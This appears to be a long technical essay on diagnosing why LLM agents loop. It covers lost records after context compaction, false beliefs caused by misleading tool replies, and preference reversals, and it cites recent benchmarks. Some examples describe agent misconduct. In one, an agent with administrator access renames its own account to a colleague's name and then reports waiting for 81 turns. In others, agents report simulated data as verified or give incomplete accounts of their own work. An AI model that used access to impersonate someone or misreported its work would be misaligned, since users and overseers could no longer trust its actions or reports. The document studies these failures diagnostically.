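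In runs that failed, 43 of 67 compactions left the success rate unchanged, so a compaction shortly before a loop is poor evidence that it caused the loop. The engineer also has to look further back than the latest compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that in current coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code, each new summary builds on the previous one and can only lose more information. The record of the cache agent's first test may have disappeared several summaries ago, in which case a comparison at the latest compaction would show no difference.

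Stronger models still write summaries that lose important information. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped the agent partway through each, and had twelve recent models summarise its history to a tenth of the original length. The same agent then continued from each summary. It solved 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve. The agent could take only as many further actions as the original successful run had needed, so some failures may be due to an unlucky detour rather than a bad summary.

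The researchers then found that, in the failed runs, the agent was 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work when a summary left out something critical. This is a correlation, but it fits what Chen and colleagues found in DeLoop when they deleted records directly.

The environment can make up for part of a lost record. When the *CompAct-Bench* agent resumed coding tasks three quarters of the way through with no history or summary, it solved 71.9% of them. With the same number of actions left but the original, unedited files, it solved 15.6%. The edited files contained the half-finished repair, so the agent could see what it had done. An undo cycle is harder to recover from because each edit erases the previous one. The cache agent's file shows the current setting but not that the agent has already tried the other one.

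### Does derailment follow a full context window?

Some evidence seems to count against memory loss. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine business for months. The agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history but could save notes. Every model derailed in some runs, and some never recovered. The paper compared the average day each model stopped making sales with the average day its context window filled up. The correlation across nine models was 0.167, so the paper concludes that the breakdowns don't stem from memory limits.

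Their data don't support such a broad conclusion. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their windows had filled and new messages were pushing out old ones, which is when lost records should start to cause trouble. The correlation is also low because of one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25, long before its window filled on day 111. Leaving it out raises the correlation to 0.81. That higher figure doesn't establish memory loss either, because a model that takes more steps per simulated day both fills its window and reaches the 2,000-message limit in fewer days.

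GPT-4o mini did worse with a window of 60,000 tokens than with 10,000, the opposite of what you'd expect if the main problem were too little history. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary in its notes every day but never read them, so the notes could not help it. The first sign of trouble was usually that the agent wrongly believed an order had arrived, which can happen while the order is still in its context window.

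These models are now old. *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a full year and adds complications such as dishonest suppliers. Its headline score is an average over five runs per model, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. That average can rank models, but it can't show whether they derail when old records disappear.

### Restore the record, move it, then ask

The tests for a single loop start from a frozen state just before the agent repeats or undoes an action. The engineer first searches the exact text the model received at that point for a record of what the agent already did. For the cache agent, that record should show that it tested both settings and what happened each time. If the record is wrong, the engineer should replace it, because adding the correct version beside it would leave the agent with a contradiction.

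If the record is missing, one group of continuations runs with it restored to its original place, and another runs with neutral text there as a control. The restored text should contain only facts, such as "With the cache on, one test failed and the run took 41 seconds," because a sentence like "don't test this again" could stop the loop whatever its cause. One line per trial is probably enough, since the wording mattered little in DeLoop.

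In a third group, the same facts appear right before the agent's next action, and a matching control has neutral text in that position. This tests whether the agent overlooks a record that is further back. If the record was in the context all along, the engineer can start with this test. An agent may still ignore a prominent record. Chen and colleagues tried a harness that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result with a warning, but the agent still proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, about as many as without the warnings.

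Testing the effect of making the record more prominent may take many more continuations than testing the effect of restoring it. If the effects are as large as those in the table of loop points above, then by the formula given earlier, detecting a drop from 53.3% to 16.5% when the record is restored would take about 23 continuations per group. Detecting a further drop from 16.5% to 4.9% when the record is made more prominent would take more than 100 per group.

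In the last test, the engineer asks the agent what it has already done. The question has to be specific, such as "Which cache settings have you tested, and what were the results?" *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents' reports on their own work referred to only about one action in eleven, so leaving an action out of an open-ended report is weak evidence that the agent has forgotten it. The engineer should also ask the same question in continuations without the record. If the agent gives the same answer there, it may be guessing.

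These answers belong in separate continuations, because each answer becomes a new and prominent record for later steps. To use this effect, the engineer can ask the question in another group of continuations and let the agent carry on. If the loop stops only in that group, the agent had the information but wasn't using it to choose its actions.

| With the record in its usual place | With the record just before the next action | When asked what it did | Likeliest explanation |
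|---|---|---|---|
| Loop stops | Loop stops | Answers correctly once the record is back | The record was missing |
| Loop continues | Loop stops | Answers correctly or wrongly | The agent overlooked the record |
| Loop continues | Loop continues | Answers wrongly | The agent misreads or distrusts the record |
| Loop continues | Loop continues | Answers correctly | Something other than a missing record |

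Each result counts only if the neutral control doesn't have the same effect.

An agent may well recall a fact when asked and still not use it when it acts, so a correct answer is only limited evidence that the agent uses its record. GPT-5-mini rarely failed to use relevant notes when Yuan and colleagues asked it questions, while Qwen3-8B often repeated calls that were plainly visible, though these were different models on different tasks. The last row of the table therefore rules out an unused record only if the loop also continues after the agent has stated the facts itself. The mistaken cache agent would meet this condition. It could list all sixteen test runs correctly and keep switching, because it is wrong about which setting those runs measured.

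## Testing whether the agent is wrong about the state of its environment

An agent with stable goals and a complete record of its actions can still loop if it is wrong about the state of its environment. Suppose a coding agent edits a file and opens a preview page to check the result. The preview shows an old copy, so the agent concludes that the editor didn't save the change and makes the same edit again. Each edit is reasonable given that belief, and the agent's goal for the file hasn't changed, even though it may seem stuck to someone reading the log.

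An engineer therefore has to ask whether each action was reasonable given what the agent believed, whatever was actually true. Suppose the agent gives probability *q* to the edit having worked. Repeating the edit costs *c* and brings a benefit *g* if the first attempt failed. Repeating it is worthwhile when

(1 − *q*) *g* > *c*

With *g* = 10 and *c* = 1, the agent should repeat the edit whenever it is less than 90% sure that the first one worked. The mistaken cache agent is reasonable in the same sense. It thinks it has measured both settings, so it picks whichever was faster in the latest comparison.

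A false belief can justify repeating an action only until enough evidence builds up against it. Suppose saves fail one time in five, and the preview is stuck on an old copy one time in twenty. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the preview is stuck is 21% after one edit fails to appear, 57% after two and 87% after three. By then the agent should check the saved file directly. If it keeps editing, it may still be acting consistently with a belief that the saves are failing, even though the evidence no longer supports that belief.

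The engineer also has to measure the agent's beliefs separately from its actions, because assuming a suitable belief or preference can make almost any action look reasonable.

### When a tool's reply is false

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, gave agents false information about their own actions and observed what the agents did next. The researchers used AppWorld, the set of simulated apps from the compaction experiments. They had GPT-5.5 work on each task and froze the run after it first changed an app's data, for example by creating a draft email.

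They then independently varied the tool's reply to the change and the state of the database. The reply either reported success, as it originally had, or was an error message ending "no application data was changed". The database either contained the change or didn't. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued from 65 such points, twice for each of the four combinations, for a total of 1,040 continuations. The table shows how many tasks the models completed.

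| | Reply reports success | Reply reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing from the database | 28% | 45% |
| Change present in the database | 49% | 38% |

When the change was missing, a false report of success lowered the completion rate from 45% to 28%. When the change was present, a true report of success raised it from 38% to 49%. The interaction measures how far the effect of the reply depends on the state of the database:

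*I* = (48.85 − 38.46) − (28.46 − 45.38) ≈ 27 points

The 97.5% confidence interval for the interaction runs from 14 to 42 points. An agent that ignored the reply and checked the database would have an interaction of zero. Pakhomov and colleagues repeated the experiment with six more models, and the interaction was clearly positive at the same confidence level in six of the eight models tested in total.

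For loops, the more revealing number is how often the agent sent exactly the same request again.

| Database and reply | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change missing, reply reports failure | 46% | 91% | 81% |
| Change missing, reply reports success | 51% | 55% | 68% |
| Change present, reply reports failure | 16% | 53% | 61% |
| Change present, reply reports success | 16% | 5% | 56% |

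Claude Sonnet 5 behaved much like the agent with the stuck preview. When the change was already in the database, a false error message raised how often the model repeated the request from 5% to 53%. In the 40 tasks where the change added a new record, the model added an exact duplicate in 51% of continuations after the false error and 4% after the true confirmation. The task and the database were the same in both groups, so a change in the model's aims is unlikely to explain the duplicates.

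GPT-5.5 repeated the request about equally often whatever the reply, so it probably checked the database. False replies still made it complete fewer tasks, so they must have done harm through something other than repeats. GPT-4o mini repeated the request in more than half of its continuations under every combination, and its interaction was close to zero, so something other than the false reply caused most of its repeats.

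A single duplicate isn't yet a loop. In these continuations, every later call went to the real tools, so an agent could discover its mistake. If a tool kept returning the false error, an agent could keep repeating itself.

Of the two replies, only the error message was explicit about whether any data had changed, so part of the effect may come from its clearer wording. The experiment also can't show how often tools mislead agents in practice, because the researchers created the mismatches. In the original AppWorld runs, all 72 changes that the tools had confirmed were in the database.

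### A true note and a false record

In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues kept the environment fixed and changed only the agent's history. They used AgentCE-Bench, where an agent fills the slots of a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up the right item for each slot. They froze 319 runs in which the agent had put a wrong item in a slot. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from four versions of the history, and the researchers measured the share of the next two or three unfinished slots that ended up correct.

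| Version of the history | Slots correct |
|---|---|
| Original, including the mistake | 50% |
| Original plus a neutral note of matched length | 51% |
| Original plus a truthful note about the mistake, with the right item | 66% |
| Rewritten so that the agent appears to have entered the right item | 44% |

The truthful note and the rewritten history both contained the right item, but only the note showed that the slot was still wrong. The rewritten history made the slot look correct, so the agent had no reason to go back to it. Removing a failed step from the history to break a loop can therefore leave the agent worse off if the step's effects are still in the environment.

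That explanation is incomplete, because about two thirds of the loss from rewriting occurred in slots that the rewritten step didn't mention. Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that part. The comparison also varied both whether the information was true and who appeared to have written it. The note arrived as a user's message, whereas the false information appeared as the agent's own action, and models may pay more attention to users.

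In a follow-up on the same 319 states, a note that only flagged the item as wrong had no clear effect. A note with only the right item raised the score by 12 points, and a full note raised it by 16. An engineer who wants to correct a false belief should therefore state the true fact, since a warning alone may do nothing.

Neutral notes can also change an agent's performance. On AppWorld, one raised Claude Sonnet 5's completion rate by about 7 points. A careful test therefore needs a group with no note as well as the neutral control.

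### How false beliefs survive contrary evidence

Agents often have evidence that they are wrong but don't act on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, mostly on tasks that involved answering research questions. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88% of those, no agent acted on the evidence. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

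An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response in any run fully removed the error. Typically, the agents made a new plan that changed the next step but relied on the same mistaken belief, and they soon looped again in a slightly different way. An agent that keeps changing its plan can therefore seem to be changing its goals when all of its plans rest on one false belief.

False beliefs didn't start every loop, though. In 17 of the 33 runs with repeated steps, the trouble began with a bad decision that the agent had enough information to avoid. In another 7 it began with a fact the agent invented, and in 6 with an observation the agent misread or dropped.

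Claude, Anthropic's language model, did all of this annotation by reading each log and filling in a form. Wang and colleagues don't report having a human annotator check its answers. For 88 runs, they could compare the step where Claude placed the start of the error with an earlier human label of the decisive mistake. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of these runs, although the labels answer slightly different questions. All 95 runs had failed, so we can't conclude from the 72% that unused evidence is more common in failures than in successes. Knowing that a run failed may also make contrary evidence look more obvious than it was at the time.

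Wang and colleagues also describe a run in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and, for the remaining 81 turns, reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

The agent's aim seems not to have changed. If it thought Alex had the question, waiting was reasonable at first. But two observations in its log showed that something was wrong, and even an agent that had messaged the right person should have tried something else long before the end. The false belief is a better explanation of why the agent started waiting than of why it never stopped. By then its context was full of its own reports that it was waiting, so copying them may have helped sustain the loop. An engineer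 could test that by replacing the reports with a one-line summary.

### Belief traps

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, offer a mathematical account of how an agent can stop learning from what it sees. In active reasoning, an agent has to ask questions to discover something hidden, such as a secret number. Let *b*(*s*\*) be the probability that the agent gives to the true answer. Its distance from the truth is

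Ψ(*b*) = −ln *b*(*s*\*)

This is 0 when the agent is certain of the truth, about 0.7 when it gives the truth a probability of 1/2, and about 4.6 when that probability is 1/100.

Each answer contains information that should bring the agent closer to the truth, but the agent may interpret the answer badly. Its expected progress in a step is the information in the answer minus the error in its update. The information has an upper limit, *K*. The crucial assumption is that the error grows with distance, so that far from the truth it is at least *m*Ψ − *c*₀ for some positive *m*. Then

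expected progress ≤ *K* + *c*₀ − *m*Ψ

and progress stops once Ψ reaches (*K* + *c*₀)/*m*. With the invented values *K* = 2, *c*₀ = 1 and *m* = 1, that happens at Ψ = 3, when the agent gives the truth a probability of about 5%. From there on, further questions don't bring it any closer on average. Zou and colleagues call this region a belief trap.

The theory depends mainly on the assumption about growing errors. Measurements of two Qwen2.5 models on a task about film preferences showed the expected pattern, which supports the assumption for that task. The theory also assumes the hidden fact is fixed, so it applies better to an agent investigating a fault than to one whose edits keep changing what it measures. The cache agent both investigates and makes edits, but the fact it has missed, that the service hasn't reloaded its settings, stays the same throughout.

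Nobody can observe Ψ in a real agent, so Zou and colleagues looked for outward signs of a trap. In the number game, the sign was a guess that earlier answers had ruled out. In a puzzle about electronic circuits, it was three questions in a row that eliminated no candidates. The researchers cut off training runs when these signs appeared, so the model wouldn't learn from the useless remainder. With one training method, accuracy on the circuit puzzle rose from 62% to 78%.

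That improvement is only weak evidence for belief traps, because cutting runs off at random, with a 10% chance at each step, also raised accuracy to 69%. The signs are weak evidence in a diagnosis too, because an agent that had lost its record or was copying its earlier questions would also ask useless questions.

*Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly that a complete history doesn't guarantee a correct belief. Its agent writes down what it thinks is currently true and what it still has to learn or do. After each step, a checker compares the new description with the evidence and looks for contradictions, such as a microwave recorded as both open and closed. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Qwen3.7-Plus completed 63% when it worked from its full history and 89% with this system. Without the checker, the system completed 74%.

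Missing records can't explain the failures of the agent that had the full history. But besides correcting the agent's beliefs, the system gave it one problem to focus on at a time and redirected it when it stopped making progress. On a test of fault diagnosis in software, the system used five times as many tokens as the plain agent. Removing the checker lowered the score on a medical benchmark by less than one percentage point, so inconsistent beliefs matter less on some tasks than on others.

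The system's rule for detecting cycles is useful for undo cycles. It compares the agent's description of the world with the one from ℓ steps earlier, for several values of ℓ, and looks for frequent matches. The cache setting always matches the setting four steps earlier, so the rule can catch the cache agent's cycle despite the test runs in between. Frequent matches show that the agent is repeating a cycle, but not that its belief is false.

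### Reading a belief from the model's activations

If the model's weights are open, an engineer can try to read its beliefs with a belief probe, a small classifier trained to predict a fact about the world from the model's activations. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Arghal and colleagues trained probes on activations from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as it navigated grids that it could see in full.

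For each square, the probe predicted whether it held a wall, an open space, the agent or the goal. A two-layer probe classified about 70% of squares correctly. On 11-by-11 grids, it reached 76%, compared with 39% for a linear probe. It placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions on average, even in the largest grids, but was worse at finding walls. Together, the predictions give an imprecise map of how the model may represent the grid.

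Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on this decoded map at each step. The agent made one of them 82.5% of the time. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. If the decoded map matches what the agent believed, many of its apparent mistakes were sensible steps towards the goal from where it thought it was.

The evidence for that reading is suggestive but not strong. Across grid sizes, the agent's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded map (87% against 82.5%). Some wrong moves would also fit a wrong map by chance, because two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal. The researchers also trained the probe to predict the real grid, so an error in the decoded map may come from the probe rather than the agent.

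A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. To check this, the researchers replaced some of the model's activations with activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once. The probe's accuracy also depended on when the activations were read. It fell from 75% before the model reasoned about its move to 60% afterwards, perhaps because the model was then representing its next move more than the map.

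An appendix to the same study examines the needless backtracking described earlier, in grids that the agent could see only in part. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.1-Thinking both walked towards dead ends that their maps already showed. They had the full history in their contexts, and a square stayed visible once the agent had seen it. Their reasoning was almost entirely about the next step and almost never about past moves. More reasoning effort didn't help GPT-OSS-20B. The backtracking looks more like a failure to use available information than a false belief, but the researchers didn't settle the cause and left this setting to future work.

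For the cache agent, an engineer would train a probe on many runs, including some where the service had loaded the latest setting and some where it hadn't. The probe might learn to recognise the words of the last tool reply instead of the model's belief, so the engineer should test it on contexts that convey the same facts in different words. This is a lot of work for one incident, and it isn't possible with most commercial models.

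### Ask what the agent believes

The easiest test is to restart the agent from the frozen state and ask it about the present state of its environment or the meaning of a result, for example, "Which cache setting was the running service using during the last test?" A good answer to "What have you done?" shows only that the agent has a record of its actions.

An even better test is to ask the agent for a prediction that a tool can check. The engineer might ask which setting the service will report if queried now, then run the query separately and compare. The agent that is wrong about the cache should predict the setting in the file, while the service reports that the cache is off.

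An agent's stated beliefs can mislead in several ways. The agent may repeat the last relevant line in its log without having used it to choose an action. It may also invent a belief that makes its latest action look sensible. Asking about a belief can also change it. For example, if the engineer asks whether the service has restarted, the agent may realise for the first time that it hasn't.

As with questions about the record, the engineer should ask in separate continuations and check whether the answers predict what the agent does. In one group, the agent answers and then carries on. If it correctly answers that the tests all ran with the cache off but keeps switching, either the stated belief isn't guiding its actions or something else is causing the loop. In another group, the agent can act first and explain afterwards. If it reports a different belief after acting, that report may be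 a justification made up to fit the action.

### Correct the belief with a note

Next, the engineer gives one group of continuations a truthful note about the state of the environment and another group a neutral note. For the cache agent, the truthful note could be "The running service has not loaded any change to its configuration file since it started." If the agent loops much less often with the truthful note than with the neutral one, a false belief was probably sustaining the loop.

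The note shouldn't mention the earlier tests, because doing so would restore a lost record as well as correct a belief. Like the restored record in the memory test, it should contain only facts, not instructions.

The number of continuations needed depends on how strongly the agent responds to the note. If a note changed the rate of looping as much as the truthful note changed the score on AgentCE-Bench, from 51% to 66%, the earlier formula would give about 165 continuations per group. A note that corrects the one fact behind a loop may well have a larger effect, in which case fewer would be needed.

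If the note doesn't change the agent's behavior, the agent may not have believed it. A second version of the test can present the same fact as a tool result, such as a status check showing when the service last loaded its settings.

### Change the world to match the belief

The engineer can also leave the context alone and change the environment so that the agent's belief is true. For the cache agent, a hidden script restarts the service after every edit. Each measurement then reflects the setting in the file, as the agent believed.

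This test distinguishes the four cache agents well. The mistaken agent should test each setting once under real conditions, see which is faster and stop. The forgetful agent will lose the new results at the next compaction and keep looping. The copying agent should continue its pattern, and the wavering agent should keep changing its priorities. The change adds no text to the context at the start, so it can't disturb a copied pattern the way a note might.

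For this test, the engineer should change the rule for counting loops to include only switches that come after both settings have had a real test. Counting any switch within ten steps as looping would include the mistaken agent's first real comparison.

Pakhomov and colleagues tried something similar on AgentCE-Bench by putting the right item into the grid, so that the rewritten history became true. The harm from rewriting shrank from 5.5 points to 1.6. This 3.9-point difference was statistically detectable, but the true difference might be smaller than 3 points, the minimum they had decided in advance would matter. Only one of the two models showed a clear difference. Making the environment match the agent's belief may therefore help less than hoped.

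Changing the environment can also end a loop without showing what caused it. If a simulated Alex Turner answered the question, the waiting agent would probably go on to clone the repository, whether it had been waiting because of a false belief or because it was copying earlier text. A better test would truthfully tell the agent that Alex has received no message, without providing a reply. If the false belief was the cause, the agent should then send the question to the right person.

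The permanent fix for a false belief is often a more informative tool. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) classify "state awareness failure", in which an agent misunderstands its position in the environment, as a separate kind of failure. They recommend that environments report changes of state explicitly. The cache agent's editor, for example, could report that it has saved the file but that the service is still using the old setting.

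### Separate a false belief from a lost record

A successful correction doesn't show where the fault began, because a lost record can cause a false belief, as it did with the repeated Fiverr order. The agent with the stuck preview has a memory fault if compaction removed the editor's reply confirming the save, and a belief fault if the agent still had that reply but trusted the preview more.

The engineer can tell these apart by separately varying whether the agent's context includes the original record, such as the editor's reply, in its original place, and whether it includes a plain statement of the current state, such as "The file on disk contains the new line." Each addition needs its own neutral control.

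| With the original record restored | With the current state given | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Loop stops | Loop stops | A lost record led to a false belief |
| Loop continues | Loop stops | The agent has the record but draws the wrong conclusion or overlooks it |
| Loop stops | Loop continues | The agent needs to know what it did, as the forgetful cache agent does |
| Loop continues | Loop continues | The agent distrusts the text, or the loop has another cause |

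Moving the original record to just before the next action, as in the memory test, shows whether the agent had overlooked it. If only the plain statement stops the loop, the agent had probably read the record but misunderstood it. Many of the runs in which Wang and colleagues found unused evidence could have either cause, since a log that never mentions the evidence doesn't show whether the agent noticed it.

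Sometimes the environment never provided the evidence, so there is no record to restore. The cache agent's log may never have shown that the service needed a restart. In that case the agent's belief is false but understandable, although sixteen tests with no consistent difference should have made it suspicious.

If neither text stops the loop, changing the environment to make the agent's belief true can help show whether the agent distrusted the note or is looping for another reason. An agent that distrusted the note should still respond to real results from its own tests. If it sees those results, describes the state of the service correctly and predicts what its tools will return, but keeps switching, a false belief about the environment is no longer a good explanation.

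## Testing whether the preference itself reversed

Suppose rewording the cache agent's context, restoring its record and correcting its beliefs all fail to stop the loop. A diagnosis of preference reversal still needs its own evidence, because each of those tests can miss the fault it is meant to detect. If the memory test detects 80% of real memory faults, a negative result only brings the odds down to about even for the engineer who thought memory loss five times as likely as a reversal, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. The list of causes may also be incomplete. For example, the agent may have no preference between the two settings.

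### What would count as evidence

A preference reversal requires both choices to offer options that are the same in everything the agent cares about. An agent that turns the cache on with an hour left and off with two minutes left may want to leave the service in a safe state when it stops. Frozen states help because they let the experimenter give the agent the same files, deadline and budget at each choice.

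The agent also needs to have the full facts and show that it understands them. Right before the choice, the experimenter tells it how fast the service runs and how old its data gets under each setting, which setting is active, and what the user asked for. In separate continuations, the agent predicts what its tools will report under each setting. If it predicts wrongly, a later change of choice may reflect a change in its beliefs rather than its preference.

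The test has to vary the order and names of the options, because a model can favour a position in a list. If a model always picks the option named first, it will choose A when offered A or B, B when offered B or C, and C when offered C or A. These answers form a cycle even though the model has no preference among the three. The same habit could cause an undo cycle if a configuration tool always lists the inactive setting first. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 models and found that those with a strong position bias were more likely to have cyclic preferences.

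Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose among investment portfolios described by expected return and risk. The models' rankings had almost no cycles. But moving a portfolio to another place in the list could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a third, plainly worse portfolio could change how strongly a model preferred one of the other two. These shifts changed a model's choices only when it was nearly indifferent, which is also when an agent is most likely to go back and forth.

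A single choice is little evidence of a preference, because a language model samples its choice from a distribution over the options. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) explains that this variability isn't irrational in itself, but that researchers need a standard for how much of the distribution must favour one option before they attribute a preference to the model. A reasonable standard for a reversal is that most continuations choose "on" from one frozen state and "off" from a later one. By the earlier formula, detecting a fall from 65% to 35% in the share choosing "on" takes about 40 continuations from each state.

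Finally, switching has to cost something. An agent with no preference can switch at random for free, but it has no reason to pay.

### Why a fixed preference can't drive a two-option loop

An agent that always prefers the cache on, and knows the current setting, makes at most one deliberate switch, which is to turn the cache on if it is off. If an agent that knows the setting deliberately switches the cache on, off, on, and off again, then it received new information, it is nearly indifferent, its preference depends on the current setting, or its preference really changed over time.

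The list of edits isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, because each change to a two-valued setting must reverse the last one. An engineer also has to count how often the agent could have changed the setting but left it alone. The cache agent had sixteen such opportunities and switched every time. If it had picked "on" with a fixed probability *p* at each one, the chance of this sequence would be *p*⁸(1 − *p*)⁸, which is at most 1 in 65,536. A nearly indifferent agent would normally have left the setting unchanged in some rounds.

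The experimenter can test the other explanations by changing the current setting at a frozen state. Half of the continuations run with the cache on and half with it off. In each one, the context matches the actual setting, and the stated facts about both settings stay the same. The last row of the table assumes that the agent is prioritizing fresh data at that moment.

| Explanation | If the cache is on | If the cache is off | At a later frozen state |
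|---|---|---|---|
| Near-indifference | Switches about half the time | Switches about half the time | Same pattern |
| Preference depends on the current setting | Usually switches | Usually switches | Same pattern |
| Priority changes over time | Usually switches | Usually leaves it off | Can be the opposite |

Some evidence suggests that models value things differently depending on whether they hold them. People usually ask more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), all the models tested did the opposite, naming lower prices when selling than when buying. An agent like that could prefer whichever setting it doesn't have. However, the test asked only for prices in dollars, and the models may have answered with what they considered a fair price. This makes it weak evidence about agents that edit files.

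When an agent keeps switching a setting on and off, whether its preference reverses depends on how we describe its options. If the options are "on" and "off", its preference reverses every time, but if they are "keep" and "change", it always prefers "change". Both descriptions fit, and either way the fix is to require a reason for each change.

A model's weights normally stay fixed during a run, so apart from chance, its priorities can change between two steps only if its context changes. An engineer can therefore remove the text added between the two frozen states, piece by piece, until the earlier choice returns. If the decisive piece is a relevant fact, the agent had a good reason to change. If it is the agent's own remark that fresh data matters more, the remark is sustaining the new choice. The change fits the definition of a reversal only if the decisive text contains nothing relevant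 to the choice.

### Switching between equally good options

An agent can switch from one setting to another and back without being incoherent. If the two settings are equally good, it loses only the effort of switching. The same is true if it can't compare them. For example, one setting may be faster and the other may give fresher data, and the task instructions may not specify how much speed to give up for data that is a minute fresher.

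Slightly improving one setting helps to distinguish an agent that is indifferent between the two from one that can't compare them. If the agent is indifferent, making the "on" setting slightly faster should lead it to prefer "on". If it can't compare the settings, the extra speed won't give it a preference, because it still can't weigh speed against freshness.

If the agent can't compare "on" with "off", it could swap the improved "on" for "off", then swap "off" for the original "on", and end up with something plainly worse than what it had. It can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up, but it has to remember what it gave up. An agent with sensible but incomplete preferences might therefore start making such losing swaps only after compaction removes the record of its earlier ones.

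Most choice experiments force an answer, which hides indifference. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, recommend letting people say they have no preference, since people who choose each option about half the time can easily produce accidental cycles in small samples. The cache agent should have the same option. If it says either setting is fine and then keeps switching, its switches aren't evidence of a reversal.

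### Put a price on switching

Let *v* be how much better the agent currently considers the other setting, *c* the cost of switching, and α how reliably the agent takes the better option. Then

ln [P(switch) / P(stay)] = α(*v* − *c*)

With α = 2, an indifferent agent (*v* = 0) switches half the time when there is no penalty for switching, but only 12% of the time when the penalty is 1. An agent whose priority has changed (*v* = 3) still switches 98% of the time with that penalty.

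Each change must have a drawback that matters in the task. For example, it could take the service down for a minute, with a limit on total downtime. The experimenter should check that the agent knows about the drawback and then offer it a swap between two identical copies of the same setting. If the agent accepts this useless swap, it isn't taking the drawback into account, so the other changes it makes don't reveal a preference.

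A refusal to pay doesn't rule out a reversal. *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump*, a forum post, points out that an agent with cyclic preferences may refuse to pay a fee larger than the strength of its preference. In the formula, the agent with *v* = 3 switches only 12% of the time when the cost is 4. The experimenter should try several prices, starting low.

Preferences that a model has just picked up from its context also weaken when following them means giving up more money. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026, *Mimicry Without Understanding*) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two imaginary currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people had preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. Each model then chose between a lottery, which paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability, and a sure amount in one currency. The models took the sure amount more often when it was in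 the currency people preferred, but this effect shrank as the sure amount fell from 10 to 5.

The price test is therefore most useful after the experimenter has removed any sentence that praises one setting.

### Three options and a real cycle

An agent with cyclic preferences over three options can loop forever without its preferences changing. A rule that looks sensible can produce such preferences. Suppose an agent must choose whether a cache keeps data for one, five or nine minutes, where shorter storage keeps the data fresher and longer storage makes the service faster. The agent prefers the fresher option unless the two times differ by less than five minutes, in which case it prefers the faster one. It therefore prefers five minutes to one, nine to five, and one to nine.

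Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, used a rule of this kind to design gambles that would lead people into cycles. The five gambles ranged in small steps from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Tversky expected people to choose the larger prize when two gambles were neighbours, because the chances looked almost the same, and the better chance when they were far apart. Eight students, selected from 18 because they seemed prone to this pattern, judged each pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. The gambles' positions varied at random, other gambles came in between, and the students knew one of their choices would be played for money.

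One student chose each gamble over the next one 75% to 85% of the time, but chose the first over the last only 15% of the time. Tversky counted this as violating weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if someone chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time, they also choose A over C at least half the time. Six of the eight students violated it, five of them significantly by Tversky's test.

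Regenwetter and colleagues argue that a consistent person can fail this standard. They imagine a student who offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places each time they meet. Two thirds of the time, she picks the alumni centre (A) over the library (B), the library over the coffee shop (C), and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. She always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught. She teaches next to a different one each day, so her ordering is ABC on Monday, BCA on Wednesday and CAB on Friday.

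| Ordering, each used a third of the time | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | Yes | Yes | No |
| BCA | No | Yes | Yes |
| CAB | Yes | No | Yes |
| Share of choices | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A better test is the triangle inequality,

*p*(A over B) + *p*(B over C) − *p*(A over C) ≤ 1

Any single ordering satisfies it, because if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C, and the third term cancels one of the first two. An average over orderings therefore satisfies it too. For the adviser, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so the adviser just passes. Suppose instead that an agent has a true cycle but chooses against its preference 10% of the time. It chooses A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.9 each, so it chooses A over C with probability 0.1. The left side is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7, and the agent fails. The experimenter also has to test the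 other ways of labelling the options, to catch a cycle that runs in the opposite direction.

Most of the evidence for cycles is much weaker under this test. For the student described above, the largest sum is 1.15, and Regenwetter and colleagues calculate that chance could easily explain the excess (*p* = 0.34). Only one of the eight students violated the inequalities significantly. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 people who had not been preselected, using three sets of gambles, and only one person violated the inequalities significantly, on two of the sets.

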